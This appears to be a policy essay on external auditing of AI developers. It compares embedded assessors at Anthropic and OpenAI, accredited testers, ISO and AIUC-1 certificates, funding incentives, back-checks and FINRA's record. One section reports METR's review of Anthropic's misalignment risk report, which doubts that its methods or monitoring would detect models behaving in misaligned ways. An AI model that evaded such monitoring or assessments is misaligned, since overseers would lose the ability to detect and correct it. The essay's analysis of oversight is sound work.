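Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord requires. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "employee-like access" for outside teams that check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the evaluation group METR now had such access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators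 see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A two-month delay would matter in this industry, because Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks.

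An assessor who is always in the building has an advantage over Gujarat's pollution auditors, who came three times a year, because a company can't hide things every day from people who work there. PIP hid its unapproved gel only when it knew an audit was coming. But METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no government agency backing it. Familiarity with the company is also a risk, as it was for the factory auditors whom Short and colleagues studied.

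### Accredited testers and commercial certificates

Singapore plans to accredit AI testers. Accreditation means an official body checks whether a tester is competent, not whether each tested product is safe. This would complement the country's chatbot info card, on which a firm can cite an assurance statement as evidence that its safeguards work. A parent reading that statement currently cannot tell whether the tester was competent. However, if the firm still chooses and pays the tester, accreditation would address incompetence but not the tester's incentive to be lenient.

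Companies can also buy certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, according to the *AI Governance Handbook*. Such a certificate shows that a firm has a system for managing risk, but not that its chatbot is safe for a teenager. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison from October 2025, says that international standards are often abstract, weren't designed for the most advanced models and are slow to change.

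AIUC-1 is narrower and covers AI agents. It comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines the certificate with insurance against an agent's mistakes.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Access | Who can hold back findings | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's proposal | Mostly industry | The body tests models itself | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear | At first nothing binding, later no US release |
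| Standards Authority (planned) | Probably its members | Unclear, but it would certify auditors | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Accord auditors | The company | The company | Unclear | The company, as nothing requires publication | A board committee sees to repairs |
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear, though METR has done earlier work unpaid | Anthropic, by agreement | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic, by narrow redaction | METR can publish |
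| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear | OpenAI, by agreement | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI, by redaction or a requested delay | The assessors can publish |
| Singapore's accredited testers (planned) | Probably the client | Probably the client | Probably up to the client | Probably the client | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | The client | The client | Records and staff, and for AIUC-1 tests of the agent | The client, apart from the certificate | No certificate, but the product stays on sale |

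Only Hassabis's proposal would eventually keep a failing model off the market, and it is the one nobody is now building in that form.

### Could a seal carry METR's verdict?

METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

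A seal reading "low risk" would accurately summarise the verdict but leave out the reason for it, which determines how long the verdict stays valid. If a model is safe because it is well behaved, a more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the verdict becomes less reliable with every release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 twenty days after METR's review.

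The doubt about methods matters as much. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that an assessment always reports "low" when this is true. If it would also report "low" in half of the cases where the risk is higher, then a "low" result should raise the outsider's confidence to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 89%.

If it would report "low" in nine-tenths of those cases, the figure is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 82%. The seal looks the same in both cases, but in the second it gives the outsider almost no information.

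Auditors have a partial solution. Besides approving or rejecting a company's accounts, they can give a qualified opinion, or decline to give one because they lack evidence. An AI label could do something similar with three short fields for the level of risk, the strength of the evidence, and what would make the verdict out of date. For METR's verdict, these would be "low", "weak" and "a more capable model". This would suit a company's purchasing team, but a parent might still take it to mean that the chatbot was safe for a child, which METR did not examine.

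Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the review led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this, but they at least know that the withheld evidence was unfavourable to Anthropic. Any agreement that allows redactions could guarantee the assessor the right to disclose whether the withheld evidence made its assessment more or less favourable.

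### Payment in money and in access

Under the Accord, the company hires its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reforms there. The board committee makes the auditor somewhat more independent of the managers whose work it reviews, but the directors also want a successful launch. If the findings from Gujarat apply here, these auditors will report fewer problems than they find, and more training or better written rules won't change that.

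METR took no fee for its contribution to the Mythos 5.2 system card, but it could still lose its access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An unpaid assessor that depends on this access has the same reason to be lenient as a certifier that depends on fees. METR still criticised Anthropic's report five days after Anthropic announced the new access. That is encouraging, although METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, which gave the company little reason to retaliate.

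A shared fund would help, but only if companies can't withdraw from it. Gujarat's pool paid auditors for audits that the law already required. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. If three developers paid equally for the Standards Authority, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three experts, proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment and that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining what "safe" means. It also warns about boards, citing FINRA, where public governors outnumber those from the industry but critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

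### Few assessors to choose from

Car owners and websites tended to move to more lenient certifiers. AI companies have fewer to choose from, since few organisations can test the most advanced models. This gives a respected assessor some protection, because a company that dropped METR after a bad report would struggle to find a replacement and would attract attention. It also makes random assignment, Gujarat's main remedy, less useful, because a draw among four assessors, two of whom may lack the right skills, is not very random.

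Companies may find it easier to shop around for a favorable auditor under the Accord. They can use any "auditor or evaluator", and large accounting and consulting firms will presumably want the work. If the Standards Authority ends up certifying auditors, it could enforce a minimum standard of quality, provided it is willing to decertify an auditor that its own members like.

Musk has suggested that leading developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. This would reverse the usual incentive to pass a model, because a company gains when its rival fails. Companies might then fail each other's models unfairly, or they might tacitly agree to go easy on each other.

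When several assessors check one company, some topics may fall outside all of their scopes. Carmakers strengthened the driver's side of their cars when only that side counted in safety ratings, and an AI company may similarly neglect topics that no assessor covers. If OpenAI agrees four scopes with four assessors, the topics that none of them covers should be listed publicly.

### Back-checks and liability

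Under the Accord, the internal team checks the controls and the external auditor checks whether those controls work, but nobody checks the auditor's work. METR's review comes closest to such a back-check, but it examined a developer's account of itself rather than a pass granted by another certifier.

Back-checks would have to work differently here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants. Retesting a random fifth of six companies would mean about one a year. Retesting part of every audit would be better. If an auditor's report makes 200 factual claims and 20 are false, a second team that rechecks 20 at random has an 89% chance of including at least one false one. That team would need the same access as the first, which companies will resist. Their concern about security is fair. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that a body with early access to every leading model would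 become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Liability is weaker still. The Accord creates no legal duties, and the PIP case showed how slowly courts can hold a certifier to account. Insurance could work faster, because an insurer that covers a badly checked agent pays within months or years. AIUC's approach gives the insurer a financial reason to be strict, but only about harms that lead to claims, such as a wrong refund from a customer-service bot. A teenager gradually ceasing to see friends probably wouldn't lead to a claim.

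Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find. A back-check can show that an audit was careless, but somebody still has to act on the result.

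### The case for industry bodies

Supporters have answers to some of this, starting with the need for expertise. Hassabis argues that a standards body needs a lot of money, mostly from industry, to hire people who could otherwise work at a leading lab and to pay for the computing power that large tests require. The Council on Foreign Relations article, which is otherwise critical, agrees that the relevant skills have moved into private companies. This is a good argument for taking the industry's money, but not for letting a company choose its own assessor, since a compulsory levy could pay the same salaries.

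Speed is a stronger argument for private bodies. Governments can be slow to make a voluntary label compulsory, as the Health Star Rating shows. A private body can change its tests every quarter, and the embedded assessors started work while Congress was still debating bills. But speed also limits what any review can do. A thirty-day review would have taken up over two-fifths of the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a substantial delay for the developer, yet thirty days is still too short to learn whether people become dependent on a chatbot.

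A company that wants the public to trust it also has a reason to hire a strict auditor, as some plants in Gujarat apparently did. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg, who opposed the standards body but signed the Accord, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Six companies under intense public attention may behave like those plants, at least until an audit threatens a launch.

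### FINRA's own record

Unlike FINRA, the bodies being set up to check AI models don't yet have enough of a history to test these arguments. The Standards Authority hasn't opened, the Accord's auditors have no deadline for their first reports, and the embedded assessors have been in place only for weeks. No study shows whether any of the three makes models safer, or even catches problems that developers would have missed.

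Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), used FINRA's public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but many found new ones in the industry, often at firms that already had more misconduct. The study can't show how advisers would have behaved without FINRA, and it was possible only because FINRA publishes the records. Still, publishing them didn't stop tolerant firms from hiring offenders.

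The records also have gaps, because brokers can ask to have complaints removed. Honigsberg and Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to offend again, so the deleted complaints would have been useful to clients. FINRA tightened the removal rules in 2023.

FINRA's worst failures concern fraud by member firms. A committee of its board concluded in 2009 that the organisation had missed several chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford, despite credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's examiners had also failed to pursue suspicious facts at Bernard Madoff's firm. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud too, so these failures do not prove that a government agency does better.

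FINRA can fine a broker or expel a firm, which ends its business with the public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet said what the Standards Authority could do if one of them released a model that had failed.
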